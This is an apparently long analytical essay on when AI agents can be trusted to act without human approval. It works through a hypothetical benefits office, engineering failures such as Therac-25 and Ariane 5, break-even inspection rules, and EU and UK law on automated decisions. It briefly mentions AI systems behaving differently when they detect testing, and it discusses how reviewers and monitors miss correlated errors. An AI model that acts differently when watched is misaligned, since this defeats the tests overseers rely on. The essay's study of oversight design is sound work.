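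New tools and new surroundings can matter just as much. In another experiment, one agent worked on a task and a second took over its files. The second agent broke the rules in 17.8% of runs when tested from a clean start, but in only 11.5% of runs in the actual relay. Testing it from a saved copy of the first agent's work gave a much closer estimate, about 11.8%. The clean-start test made the agent look more dangerous than it was, but an organisation can't count on the error going that way. If the benefits office gives its letter-writing agent access to another agency's database, the earlier letters are not evidence of how well it will use that database.

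The cases may change while the agent stays the same. The office might take over a neighbouring town where many claimants receive payments through a relative's account. An agent that treats mismatched names as a sign of fraud, or one that ignores them, could do much worse there than on the cases in its record.

The promotion itself may also change people's behaviour. Suppose that two bank-change requests in 1,000 are fraudulent and the agent accepts half of them. It gets one request in 1,000 wrong, which is the office's limit. If fraudsters then learn that nobody checks bank changes any more, and fraudulent requests rise to 20 in 1,000, the same agent gets ten in 1,000 wrong. An error rate depends on who sends the requests as well as on the agent, so a record made while a reviewer was discouraging fraud can't show what the rate will be after she leaves.

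AI systems may also behave differently when they can tell that they are under test.

Zhao and colleagues tested one family of models in two simulated settings, and they added checks rather than removing them. The argument about looser checks rests mainly on the simple logic that an action which never took effect left no result to record.

### Three records that misled

Engineers have made similar mistakes with machines far better documented than any benefits agent. Three cases show how a good record can mislead. They are well known because they ended badly, so we can't use them to estimate how often this happens.

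*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses, causing deaths and serious injuries. A cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, had treated more than 500 patients with the machine over two years before the centre's first serious accident. In March 1986, an operator there typed the code for X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected it to electrons, but part of the software missed the correction. The patient should have received 180 rads, but later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads in a small area. He died five months later. Another patient died after the same thing happened to him in April.

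The fault appeared only when someone edited the prescription quickly, as operators do after long practice. Two years of treatments by operators who were still getting faster were therefore poor evidence of what would happen once they were fast.

The older Therac-20 had the same fault. Leveson and Turner report that a physicist in Chicago traced its blown fuses to students who edited the settings in unusual ways. The fault was only a nuisance because independent hardware circuits kept the beam off when it occurred, much as a reviewer in an approval queue stops a bad decision from taking effect. The manufacturer reused some of the Therac-20's software routines in the Therac-25 but relied largely on software for safety. Any good record the Therac-20 had reflected the software and the circuits together, so it did not show that the software would be safe without them.

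Accidents were also missing from the Therac-25's own record. In December 1985, a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed striped reddening of the skin. The hospital considered whether her heating pad had caused it, and the manufacturer wrote that no malfunction could have caused the damage. The staff recognised that she had received an overdose only after a second overdose at the same hospital about a year later. They had trusted the machine partly because the manufacturer claimed its recent changes had made the machine safer by "at least five orders of magnitude".

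Leveson and Turner warn against blaming one programming error, because they think the basic mistake was building a machine that depended on software for its safety. Thirty years later, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that software often controls even the hardware backups that remain. An office has a similar weakness if it uses a second copy of the same AI model to check the first.

The first Ariane 5 rocket failed in June 1996 while running software that had worked well on Ariane 4. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a function that aligned the navigation system before launch. On Ariane 4, the function kept running for 50 seconds after the navigation system entered flight mode, in case of a hold in the last seconds of the countdown. Ariane 5 did not need this, but the engineers kept it, presumably to avoid changing working software. The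 new rocket gained horizontal speed much faster, so one value became too large for the space the program had reserved for it, and the navigation unit shut down. The backup, which ran identical software, had already shut down for the same reason. The rocket broke up about 40 seconds into the flight sequence.

The engineers had identified seven variables that could cause such an error and protected four. They left this one unprotected because they believed it could not get large enough, which was presumably sound for Ariane 4. But nobody tested the unit with Ariane 5's flight path, and the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board concluded that a ground test with simulated signals would have exposed the fault. The Board saw a definite risk in assuming that "previous use on Ariane 4" had validated the equipment. It also rejected the view that software is correct until somebody shows a fault, and wanted engineers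 to assume software is faulty until they had used good methods to show it was correct.

The space shuttle Challenger broke up after launch in January 1986 with seven people on board. The warning signs were in the record, but officials had read them as reassurance. Hot gas had damaged the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster rockets' joints, on several earlier flights. *An Accident Rooted in History*, by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, describes how managers at NASA and its contractor first failed to recognise the problem, then failed to fix it, and finally accepted it as a risk of flying.

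In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman criticised officials for claiming that the shuttle's seals had a safety factor of three. On an earlier flight, gas had eroded a seal to a depth of a third of its radius, and in an experiment a seal had failed only when cut a full radius deep. Feynman objected that the designers had not expected the seals to erode. Any erosion meant that nobody understood how the seal was behaving, and the next flight could be worse. He compared the officials' reasoning to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette.

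Feynman found that the standards for the shuttle's main engines had slipped too. American aviation regulators counted a crack in a turbine blade as a failure, but NASA came to count only a complete fracture, and he noted that no engine had yet failed by that definition.

The benefits office could make the same mistake by counting a proposal as clean when the reviewer corrected it before approval. The comparison isn't exact, because reviewers are supposed to catch errors, whereas the O-rings weren't supposed to erode. But each error she corrected would have gone through without her.

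### Repairing the record

A second person can help find what the reviewer missed by deciding some of the same cases without seeing the agent's proposal or the first decision. Suppose they both check 1,000 letters independently. The first reviewer finds ten wrong letters and the second finds 20, with four on both lists. The first reviewer found four of the second's 20, which suggests that she catches 20% of wrong letters. If her ten are a fifth of the total, there are about 50 wrong letters, although the record shows ten. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish live in a lake.

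This estimate is rough because only four letters are on both lists. It is also likely to be too low, because two people tend to find the same easy mistakes and miss the same hard ones. Checking what actually happened avoids some of this problem. If the office telephones claimants after a bank change, on a number that was on file well before the change, the call may expose a fraud that would have fooled any number of people reading the form. The office should also read a sample of incoming messages from the beginning, to find grants the agent should have proposed.

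Planted mistakes let the office correct the record for the reviewer's catch rate. If she catches 20% of them and rejects 1% of real letters, the agent's error rate is probably nearer 5%. The catch rate is itself an estimate, so the corrected figure is uncertain too. A reviewer who catches 40 of 50 planted bank changes may have a true catch rate as low as 67%, and at that rate the office would need about 4,470 clean changes instead of 2,995. The correction works only if the planted mistakes are about as hard to notice as the real ones.

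Neither method shows how the agent performs alone, so where the office can undo the harm, it should also try the system without review. After excluding any letters that might reveal an address to the wrong person, it could let the agent send ten of the day's 50 letters directly. The ten should be chosen at random, because a reviewer would probably pick easy ones. Somebody would check them all the next morning. Within six working days, the office would have 59 letters sent without review. At an error rate of 5%, about three of them would be wrong, and second letters could correct most of those.

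Such a trial is unsuitable for benefit stops, which the office can't fully reverse. Even for letters, a short trial won't show how people behave once they know nobody is checking. The office should therefore keep checking a random sample after promotion.

For actions too harmful to try on claimants, the office can test the agent in a copy of its systems. After the Ariane failure, the inquiry board recommended complete tests with realistic input data and as much real equipment as feasible (ESA, *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*). Zhao and colleagues show how old records can reduce the effort such tests take. They used 7,200 logged episodes to ask whether either of two new checks would keep harm at or below 25%. Each check would refuse risky actions and let the agent try again. From the log alone, they could only place harm between 24.4% and 34.5% with one check and between 10.0% and 45.1%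 with the other.

They then restored saved copies of the system at the points where the checks would have stepped in, and let the agent continue from there. This gave estimates of 27.9% and 15.8%, close to the 28.8% and 16.5% in live runs, and led to the same decisions about both checks. It took about half as many calls to the agent as a live test large enough to decide on both checks. The benefits office could do something similar with rejected bank changes, letting the agent continue in a copy of its system with no connection to real accounts. The office would still have to guess what the claimant, the bank or a fraudster would do next.

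The office's records limit what it can learn later. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tests, a log that recorded when harm happened supported an upper limit of 6.4% on harm under a stricter check. Without the timing, the limit from the same episodes rose to 15.9%, because nobody could tell which harm would have happened before the check could prevent it. For each proposal, the office should keep the agent's original version, the reviewer's changes, the model version, and the outcome, all with dates.

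The count of clean decisions should start again after a material change, such as a new model, new tools, a new group of claimants or a new source of data. A change that only adds a check may not count as material, since the old record can often show what the check would have stopped. The office can also run a new model on the old cases to see where its proposals differ. This may reveal problems early, but agreement on old cases doesn't show how the model will handle new ones.

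When decisions are rare, rebuilding the record after a reset takes a long time, so the office should decide in advance which changes will trigger a reset and require its supplier to announce them. If it waits until an update arrives, everyone involved will have a reason to call the change minor.

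## Why some decisions should keep human approval whatever the record

Suppose the benefits office now has an accurate record of how often its agent is wrong, and the agent hasn't changed since. Many people would still want a person to approve any decision to stop a household's benefit. They might say that a wrongful stop does a lot of harm, that the office can't undo it, that one system can repeat the same mistake in every case, or that the office owes the household a person who can answer for the decision. Some of these reasons support a check, but not necessarily a human one, and only the last would still apply if the agent never made a mistake.

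### Severity and the break-even rule

A clean record is a count of errors, so it estimates how often they happen and not how bad they are. To take severity into account, the office has to compare what review costs with what it prevents. On an average decision, review prevents:

loss prevented = failure rate × catch rate × loss from one wrong action

The office should remove review only if this is less than the cost of review, which means:

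failure rate < cost of review / (catch rate × loss from one wrong action)

Suppose a review costs £5, the reviewer catches every error, and wrongly stopping a benefit does £50,000 of harm on average. The break-even failure rate is then 5/50,000, or 1 in 10,000, which is the office's limit for benefit stops. By the same calculation, its limit of 1 in 1,000 for bank changes corresponds to £5,000 of harm per error, and its limit of 5% for letters corresponds to £100. A manager who thinks a wrong letter does less than £100 of harm has a reason to loosen that limit.

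Factories have used a similar rule for decades. Baudin (2017) traces it to *Out of the Crisis* (1986), by the statistician W. Edwards Deming, and SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) works through two of Deming's examples. A television maker tested every circuit it bought, at 30 cents each, and each defect cost $30 to fix. Testing them all would have saved money only if more than 1 in 100 were defective. Only 15 in 100,000 were, so the tests wasted about 30 cents a circuit, or $17.76 on a set with 60 circuits. In a department store, it cost 25 cents to check a transaction and $500 to correct a mistake later, so checking every transaction would save money if more than 1 in 2,000 were wrong. The actual rate was 1 in 1,000, so it was cheaper to check them all.

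Deming's rule assumes a stable process, a final test that finds any defective part before the product leaves the factory, and a supply of spare parts. The benefits office has no final test, and it can't replace a household the way a factory replaces a part. Even under "no inspection", a factory does enough checks to confirm that the process is stable.

Deming hoped that manufacturers would improve their processes until they could stop inspecting everything. Papadakis, a quality supervisor who applied Deming's inspection rule to real factory cases, found several where this did not happen over a long period, so full inspection "remains necessary indefinitely". An organisation can therefore have to keep reviewing for the foreseeable future because of costs alone.

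The catch rate changes the result in a way that may seem backwards:

| Catch rate | Break-even failure rate for benefit stops |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 80% | 1 in 8,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 20% | 1 in 2,000 |

The worse the reviewer, the easier it is to justify removing her, because the office gets less for its £5, even though the agent is no safer. If the agent gets one stop in 2,000 wrong, the average loss without review is £25 a decision. A reviewer who catches 20% of the errors cuts that loss to £20, but her review costs £5, so the total is still £25. If a reviewer who takes ten minutes and telephones the household costs £10 and catches 80%, the total falls to £15. Before it removes a poor review, the office should work out what a better one would save.

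The loss from a wrong action is the hardest figure to estimate, because the worst outcomes may be rare even among errors. Suppose that 49 wrongful stops in 50 do £500 of harm each, and the other one ends in a death, which the office values at £2.5 million. The average loss is about £50,000. An office that has seen ten wrongful stops has an 82% chance of having seen none that ended in a death. In that case it would set the break-even rate at 1 in 100, which is a hundred times too lenient, even though its record was accurate.

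Managers may also underestimate the loss because they rarely see it. *Designing for Doubt* (2026), which argues that agents should sometimes decline to act, points out that the drawbacks of friction are immediate and visible. The harm from an unauthorised action comes later, involves several parties and is hard to trace. The benefits office pays its reviewer every month, but an eviction would appear in another agency's figures or not be recorded at all.

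One objection to the severity argument is that people may make more mistakes than the agent. The break-even rule assumes that review only removes errors, but a reviewer also rejects some correct proposals. With emergency grants, the harm from those rejections could easily outweigh the benefit of catching errors. Suppose the agent is wrong about 5% of grants, and each wrong payment loses £100. A reviewer who catches every error saves an average of £5 a proposal. If she also rejects 2% of the correct proposals, and each refusal does £500 of harm to a family, she adds about £9.50 of loss a proposal. Her review would then cause a net loss of about £4.50 a proposal, even if the review itself were free.

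*Who May Overrule the Agent* (2026) reports something similar from tests in which the reviewers were AI models, not people. Broad power to replace the agent's proposals gave reviewers more chances both to correct mistakes and to spoil good work. Mistral replaced proposals even when they were correct. Qwen kept proposals by default, which protected the correct ones but left many rule violations in place. When reviewers could overrule the agent only with evidence, they corrected fewer mistakes but also spoiled less good work.

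The objection is weaker for benefit stops because the reviewer can block a stop but can't order one. An entitled household loses its benefit only if the agent and the reviewer both get it wrong. The only harm she can add is to block a correct stop, which keeps money going to a household that is no longer entitled to it. If she blocks 2% of correct stops, and each costs the office £200 before someone looks at the case again, review adds about £4 of loss per decision. That raises the break-even rate from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 5,600.

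### Why "never" needs another premise

The break-even rule sets a failure-rate limit above zero however large the loss, so some finite number of clean decisions would be enough to show that the agent is below it. If a wrongful stop did £5 million of harm, the limit would be one in a million, and the office would need about three million clean stops, which it could not collect in practice.

A rule that some decisions must always have human approval needs a basis other than the record. Taneja and Weber base theirs on a tolerable failure rate of zero for every class of decision above a certain severity. But they chose that rate, and an earlier draft of their table gave some of the same classes, including putting software into live use, a threshold of 598 clean runs, which contradicted the product's own policy.

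A literal tolerance of zero is also hard to defend. Human reviewers make mistakes too, so an office that tolerated no wrongful stops could never stop anyone's benefit, with or without an agent.

Taneja and Weber justify their policy by saying that "no clean record makes an unrecoverable action recoverable". This is true, but it doesn't mean that no record can justify the action. A fatal car crash is as unrecoverable as anything on their list, yet a record of over 270 million miles is a good reason to let Waymo's cars drive without a person at the wheel.

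The difficulty of gathering evidence could instead justify a permanent exception. Jarmak argues that if failures are rare and severe, an organisation may never make enough observations for its own record to justify release from review, even if every outcome has been clean. She recommends always requiring human approval for irreversible actions with wide effects. Her own agents may restart services without asking, but they need confirmation each time they delete a branch, a separate line of work in a code repository.

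Scarce evidence is a good reason for the benefits office to keep its reviewer today, since it would need about 120 years of clean benefit stops to justify going without one. But pooled records or tests on old cases could ease the shortage, so an exception based on it lasts only while evidence is scarce.

Another possible premise is that money can't make up for the loss. The break-even rule adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them. At the break-even point, the office saves £5 on each of 10,000 stops, and one household suffers £50,000 of harm. The office keeps the savings, while the household may lose its home. Compensation would help with some of this, but it can't help someone who has died or give children back the months they spent in care.

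Still, public bodies accept risks of this kind all the time. A city that runs buses knows that one may eventually kill somebody. If nothing could outweigh a wrongful stop, a single £5 review wouldn't be enough, and the office would have to keep adding reviewers. The premise supports a stricter limit than the sums alone would, especially where protection is cheap, as it is in this office, where reviewing every benefit stop costs £1,250 a year.

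Neither premise holds at every failure rate. For that, the reason for human approval has to be about something other than error.

### Irreversibility and the value of waiting

Economists have worked out why irreversible decisions call for extra caution. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, concluded that efficient policy would generally restrict irreversible development to some extent. Fisher and Krutilla (1983) build on their model in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*. A government that leaves a wilderness alone can still develop it later, but if it develops the land and then learns that a valuable plant grew there, it can't undo the loss. Fisher and Krutilla define option value as the gain from being able to learn before making the irreversible choice. In their model, this gain is never negative, and preservation is more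 likely to be the best choice if time brings new information.

One example is the geysers in Yellowstone National Park. Congress can repeal the law that protects them, but if a power company draws off the hot water until the geysers stop erupting, no known technique will bring them back.

A benefit stop works in much the same way. Suppose the agent proposes a stop because a household seems to have moved away, and there is a 1% chance that it is still there. If a wrong stop causes a loss of £50,000, stopping the benefit at once has an expected loss of £500. The office could instead pay £200 for one more week and find out for certain. That £200 is wasted only if the household has gone, so the expected waste is £198. Waiting is therefore the better choice, even though the stop is 99% likely to be right.

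The office gains only because it learns something during the week. Otherwise it would have spent £200 and would face the same decision. A reviewer who spends five minutes on the form that the agent has already read may learn nothing new. An automatic letter asking the household to reply within a week could be more useful than her approval. When an action can't be undone, that is a reason to look for new information first, whether or not a person does the looking.

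Waiting an extra week costs more than it saves if the chance of error is below about 1 in 250. A £5 telephone call that would settle the matter is worth making unless the chance of error is below 1 in 10,000.

When decisions are irreversible, the office may also find out that the agent is unreliable only after it has done lasting harm. If the office ends human review of benefit stops too early, it will discover the agent's mistakes when people are evicted.

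Fisher and Krutilla treat irreversibility as a matter of degree. A manufacturer who makes too much of a product can make less next month, but one who builds too large a factory can't easily get the money back. They add that even when a loss can be reversed, doing so may cost so much or take so long that the same caution makes sense. A family that spends eight months in temporary housing before finding another home has suffered this kind of loss, even if the office paid the arrears within a week.

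The comparison with nature is imperfect because Fisher and Krutilla worry about options that a whole society loses, such as a species. They observe that the death of a single animal causes little general concern if its species can still reproduce. One eviction likewise hardly changes society's options, so the argument applies to decisions to stop benefits only if each household's future counts in its own right. A benefits office should be willing to accept that premise.

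A more practical objection is that delay does harm too. The argument rests on the assumption that waiting leaves things as they are. This is roughly true of a benefit stop, because the household keeps its income while the reviewer decides. But a family waiting for an emergency grant goes without food, while a wrong grant loses at most £100. The same reasoning therefore supports approval before a benefit stop, but paying a grant first and checking it afterwards. So it would be a mistake to put "all payment decisions" on a list of permanent exceptions.

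Some decisions can do irreversible harm whether they are rushed or delayed. A claimant who has left a violent partner may ask to be paid into a new bank account because he controls the old one. If the request is genuine, every day of delay may leave her without money. If it is fraudulent, approving it too quickly sends her money to a stranger. Since either mistake could be irreversible, irreversibility is no guide to whether to wait, but it is a good reason for someone to look at the request within minutes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a paper about AI in software security, lists five criteria for deciding how much autonomy to allow: time-criticality, consequence, reversibility, how easily someone can verify the result, and exposure to attackers.

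Delay can also weaken the exception. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) warns that a bottleneck gives organisations an incentive to review less. It recommends pausing only the steps that depend on the action awaiting approval. For example, while a decision to stop a benefit awaits approval, the agent could still ask the landlord for records, but it couldn't send the closing letter. Once the reviewer has decided, the software rechecks the dependent steps against current information.

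### One system making the same mistake

An agent deciding on benefit stops that misreads a new kind of pension statement is likely to misread it in every case. When twenty officers make these decisions, a misunderstanding may affect only the cases handled by one or two of them.

Suppose 1% of the office's 250 stops a year are wrong on average. If the errors are independent, the office can expect two or three wrongful stops a year, and the chance of ten or more is well below one in a thousand. If instead each year carries a 1% chance that a single fault makes every stop wrong, the long-run average is the same, but a year in which the fault occurs has 250 wrongful stops.

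Whether this is worse depends on how the harm adds up. If 250 wrongful stops did 250 times the harm of one, both arrangements would be equally bad on average. They probably do more harm than that, because the charities, housing officers and appeals staff who could help three households would struggle to help 250. But a repeated fault is easier to notice and repair than scattered mistakes by twenty people. If somebody is looking at the cases, they should spot it long before the 250th.

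The main objection to this argument is that people's mistakes are only partly independent. Ghanem describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 programs written independently from one specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. Officers who learned the job from one manual probably make similar mistakes too.

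Shared mistakes also make a reviewer less useful, and Ghanem's model shows by how much. Let *b* be the chance that the agent gets a case wrong, and *t* the chance that the reviewer would miss the error. Both vary from case to case, and the share of actions that go through wrong is:

errors that escape = average *b* × average *t* + covariance of *b* and *t*

The covariance is positive if the same cases tend to mislead both the agent and the reviewer. Suppose one case in ten is hard. The agent gets 10% of the hard cases wrong and none of the easy ones, or 1% overall. The reviewer would miss 65% of errors in hard cases and 15% in easy ones, or 20% averaged over all cases. If the agent's errors and the reviewer's misses were independent, 0.2% of cases would be wrongly approved. The actual figure is 0.65%, because all the agent's errors are in hard cases, where the reviewer misses 65% of them.

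The reviewer caught only 35% of the agent's own mistakes, but an office that seeded errors into randomly chosen cases would measure a catch rate of 80%. The miss rates are therefore 65% and 20%, and Ghanem calls their ratio, here 3.25, the coincident-failure ratio.

A second AI model might well share more of the agent's mistakes than a person does. Ghanem cites research by Goel and colleagues, who found that the errors of different language models become more alike as the models become more capable. Ghanem also makes the wider claim that systems built on the same kind of model fail together when they write, defend and test software, but acknowledges that this is still a hypothesis, and it concerns software, not benefits.

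This argument supports an independent check, which need not be human. According to Ghanem, a different kind of model, a conventional program or a mathematical proof can restore independence for the faults it covers. At the benefits office, a short program could compare each proposed stop with the housing register and hold any case where the two disagree. The program's mistakes would have little to do with how the agent reads letters. A person is more useful for problems that nobody thought to write a program for.

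An approval queue wastes some of that usefulness because, as Ghanem notes, a person who reads the machine's conclusion before forming her own view is no longer independent of it. With only one benefit stop a day, the office could easily have an officer decide from the evidence before looking at the agent's proposal.

### Someone who can answer for the decision

Severity, irreversibility and shared error are reasons to keep human approval because an agent might make mistakes, so in principle they would no longer apply to a sufficiently accurate agent. But the argument from answerability holds that when a public office takes away a household's income, it owes the household a person who can explain the decision, listen to objections and take the blame if it was wrong. An AI system can produce an explanation but can't take the blame, so a person should make the decision, however accurate the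 system is.

The argument is most convincing for decisions that take something important away from people. It is weaker for minor changes, such as correcting a postcode, because hardly anyone needs an official to answer for them.

The claim that software can't be answerable has a weaker and a stronger version. Ghanem makes the weaker one, that current governance rules don't allow organisations to delegate accountability to a machine. The paper counts accountability among three functions that remain for people, along with authority over what the system should do and the power to halt it as a last resort. Governance rules can change, however. The stronger version is that blame and punishment mean nothing to software, whatever the rules are.

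The weakest step in the argument is from answerability to approval in advance. The head of the office could answer for the policy of using the agent, and an officer could answer for a particular decision if the household appealed. Library fines can work this way, with nobody reviewing a fine until the borrower complains. Stopping a benefit is different because the harm can be irreversible. The household loses its income before the appeal begins, and an official who can explain the mistake can't give back a lost home. The two arguments together therefore support approval in advance more clearly than answerability alone.

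The person also needs control. Jarmak draws on work by Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, who hold that responsibility should match a person's ability and authority to control the outcome. If somebody has more responsibility than control, Jarmak argues, the organisation should give that person the authority, access, tools and time they lack, or move the responsibility to whoever has them. She suggests asking who can explain an action, who could have stopped it at each stage, and who could reverse it. If the benefits office's answer is always "the software supplier", its reviewer isn't answerable in any useful sense. Jarmak describes the research on this as thin, and one of her two sources is an interview study of 103 people who use partly automated cars.

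Some claimants might prefer an accurate decision to one that a person answers for. Here they don't have to choose, because the reviewer can only block a stop, so human approval can't make wrongful stops more common. The choice is harder in medicine, where a doctor who overrules a correct diagnosis can harm the patient.

A more damaging objection is that the reviewer may shield a bad system from scrutiny. *AI Agents Under EU Law* reports a legal analysis by Fink, who warns that the overseer can become a "liability sponge" for failures she could not prevent, and that more oversight may mean fewer other safeguards. For example, the benefits office might skip testing its agent because a person checks every decision. Households could then be worse off with a nominal review than with none.

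*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that if people approve proposals as a formality, the agent is more autonomous in practice than the policy specifies. The paper therefore calls for evidence that review is real, including tests with deliberately planted errors and quality checks on a sample of reviews.

This objection is a good argument against nominal review, but it doesn't show that the decision needs no real review. If the office's reviewer fails these tests, the office can give her fewer cases and more time, or have an officer decide on benefit stops without the agent. Letting the agent act alone because its reviewer was ineffective would end the pretence of review but leave the household with no protection. The objection does mean that requiring a person to approve every stop is not enough, and that the office should also have to show that the person is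 able to refuse.

### When an exception may change

A permanent list can also preserve outdated judgements. Whoever writes it has current agents and procedures in mind, and few managers will want to be the one who removed an item. Some items may be too broad from the start. In an audit of their tool, Taneja and Weber counted deleting a build directory as a destructive action, although a program can usually regenerate the files in it. If a list requires approval for every deletion, people will keep approving such commands for no good reason.

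This objection is not decisive, because a permanent exception can still be changed. It is permanent only in the sense that a clean record is never enough to end it. Even if an agent had stopped benefits correctly 10,000 times, its next wrongful stop would do as much harm as if it had been the agent's first decision. If the office found a way to prevent or undo that harm, the reason for the exception would change, even if the agent's record were short.

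*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists several ways to make an agent's actions easier to reverse. The agent can prepare a draft, do a trial run without real effects, move a file to a recycle bin instead of deleting it, or carry out an action in stages. The office could stage a bank account change by sending £1 to the new account and waiting for the claimant to confirm the change through a telephone number already on file. If this cut the average loss from a wrong change from £5,000 to £500, the break-even failure rate would rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The office would then need 299 clean changes, which would take about 15 weeks instead of three years.

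Benefit stops are harder to make reversible. Suppose the office gives four weeks' notice, keeps paying during that time, and nine out of ten wrongly selected households object before the payments stop. The average loss falls from £50,000 to £5,000. But the extra payments cost about £800 for each household that has lost its entitlement, or roughly £200,000 a year, while reviewing all the stops would cost £1,250 a year. The office may have good reasons to give notice, but replacing review with notice wouldn't save money. The households that don't open the letter may also be the least able to cope without the payments.

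An undo procedure should count only if it works. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which covers AI agents that run computer networks, describes what a reviewer should receive before approving a change: the checks already completed, a plan for introducing the change in stages, and the conditions and steps for reversing it. Anyone who proposes to end an exception could provide the same, along with the results of a trial reversal. At the benefits office, such a trial might show that payments resume within an hour, but not that a landlord would take a family back.

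The evidence that could justify a revision depends on why the exception exists:

| Reason for the exception | Could justify revising it | Could not |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are too costly | Proof that the average loss is much lower | A record that counts errors but not their harm |
| Evidence is too scarce | Pooled records, or tests on enough suitable old cases | A few hundred more clean decisions |
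| The office can't undo the harm | A tested way to restore the person's situation | Any number of clean decisions |
| One fault can affect every case | An independent check that covers the same faults | Agreement from a second copy of the same model |
| The household needs someone who can answer | Another point, before the harm, where a person can hear the household and change the outcome | Any accuracy figure |

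An exception may rest on several of these reasons, and the office should then address each one before ending the exception. If lost tenancies could be restored, irreversibility would be a much weaker reason for keeping human approval, but the household might still be entitled to a person who can answer for the decision.

A heavier workload doesn't justify a revision either. If the office stopped ten benefits a day instead of one, review would cost ten times as much and prevent ten times as much harm, so the break-even failure rate would still be 1 in 10,000.

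## How laws and organisations write these exceptions

A benefits office that wants a person to approve every decision to stop someone's benefits needs a rule its staff and software can apply. It has to specify which actions the rule covers, and whether the person reviews a case before the decision or only after somebody objects. Legislators and engineers have written quite different rules, but an AI system's clean record alone rarely changes them.

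### A right to a human decision

The European Union's data protection law is *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), usually called the GDPR. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Stopping a household's benefit has a legal effect, while correcting a postcode normally does not.

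An organisation may still make a decision automatically if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment, that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, although it is worded as a "right". An organisation can therefore break it even if nobody claims the right or complains.

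The case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman called OQ in the judgment. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA told her what her score was and roughly how it calculated scores, but it kept the factors and their weights secret. It said the lenders made the actual decisions. But according to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer a loan.

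The CJEU concluded that calculating the score was itself a decision under Article 22, because the bank drew strongly on it. If the bank alone had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score, and the bank could not have done so because it did not know how SCHUFA had produced it.

Having a clerk at the end of a process therefore doesn't necessarily make the result a human decision. The judgment doesn't establish that every approval queue with a high approval rate is illegal. It concerned a score that one company passed to another, and a reviewer may approve nearly everything because the agent is nearly always right. But an office with such a high approval rate should be able to show what the reviewer considered apart from the agent's proposal.

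Accuracy is not among the three exceptions, so a system with a million correct decisions would still need a contract, a law or consent. Performance does matter once an exception applies, since the CJEU said that a law authorising automated decisions must require measures to minimise errors and give people at least the right to human intervention.

The exception that matters for a benefits office is the one for decisions authorised by law, because the office has no ordinary contract with its claimants and a family that needs the money is hardly free to refuse consent. A parliament could authorise automatic benefit stops, with safeguards, before any agent had stopped a payment.

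### From prohibition to permission

The United Kingdom's version of the General Data Protection Regulation has four new articles in place of Article 22. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, they took effect on 5 February 2026 and replaced a general prohibition with a more permissive system of safeguards.

The main remaining restriction covers decisions that use special categories of data, such as health or ethnic origin. For these, the organisation needs either explicit consent or a substantial public interest combined with a contract or legal authority. It may automate most other significant decisions if it tells the person about the decision, lets them make representations and contest it, and provides human intervention if they want it.

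The invented office pays in pounds, so these rules would presumably apply to it. If its agent stopped a benefit because a household moved away, the law would generally let the agent act alone. If the agent relied on a medical report, the stricter conditions would apply. Two benefit stops in the same action class could fall under different rules, depending on which documents the agent relied on.

A right to ask for a person also doesn't help much if the family learns about the stop when its rent payment fails. Ministers can make regulations about when the safeguards must operate, so they could require that to happen before the harm. Until they do, an office that wants a person to approve each stop in advance has to put that in its own policy.

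Under the British rules, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Approving 80 proposals without reading them would presumably not count as meaningful involvement. But ministers can specify by regulation what counts, so which decisions are treated as solely automated could change even if reviewers work the same way.

The EU has considered loosening Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, campaigned against a European Commission proposal that it said would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. It later reported in *The Digital Omnibus* that a draft compromise among member states had dropped this change.

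### When a person must decide first

The EU's AI Act instead starts from what a system is for. It classifies as high-risk the systems that public authorities use to judge whether people are eligible for essential benefits, so the office's agent would probably count as high-risk if the office were in the EU. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it.

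None of this requires a person to approve each decision. An office could comply with Article 14 by keeping a properly equipped person on the loop, although the GDPR might still require more.

Article 14 is much stricter about remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If two reviewers each missed 20% of false matches, and their misses were independent, 4% would get past both. The figure would be higher if the same blurred photograph misled them both.

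However, EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person check for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider the check disproportionate. A false match in these fields could lead to an arrest or a deportation. The reason for the waiver is the burden of checking, not proof that the system is accurate.

Evidence could lead the Commission to remove a use from the AI Act's high-risk list. The Commission can do this if the use no longer poses a significant risk and its removal does not reduce overall protection. That judgement concerns a whole kind of system, so one office's clean record would not be enough.

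These duties do not apply yet. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the EU's institutions agreed on a new timetable in May. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to AI used in areas such as benefits and biometric identification.

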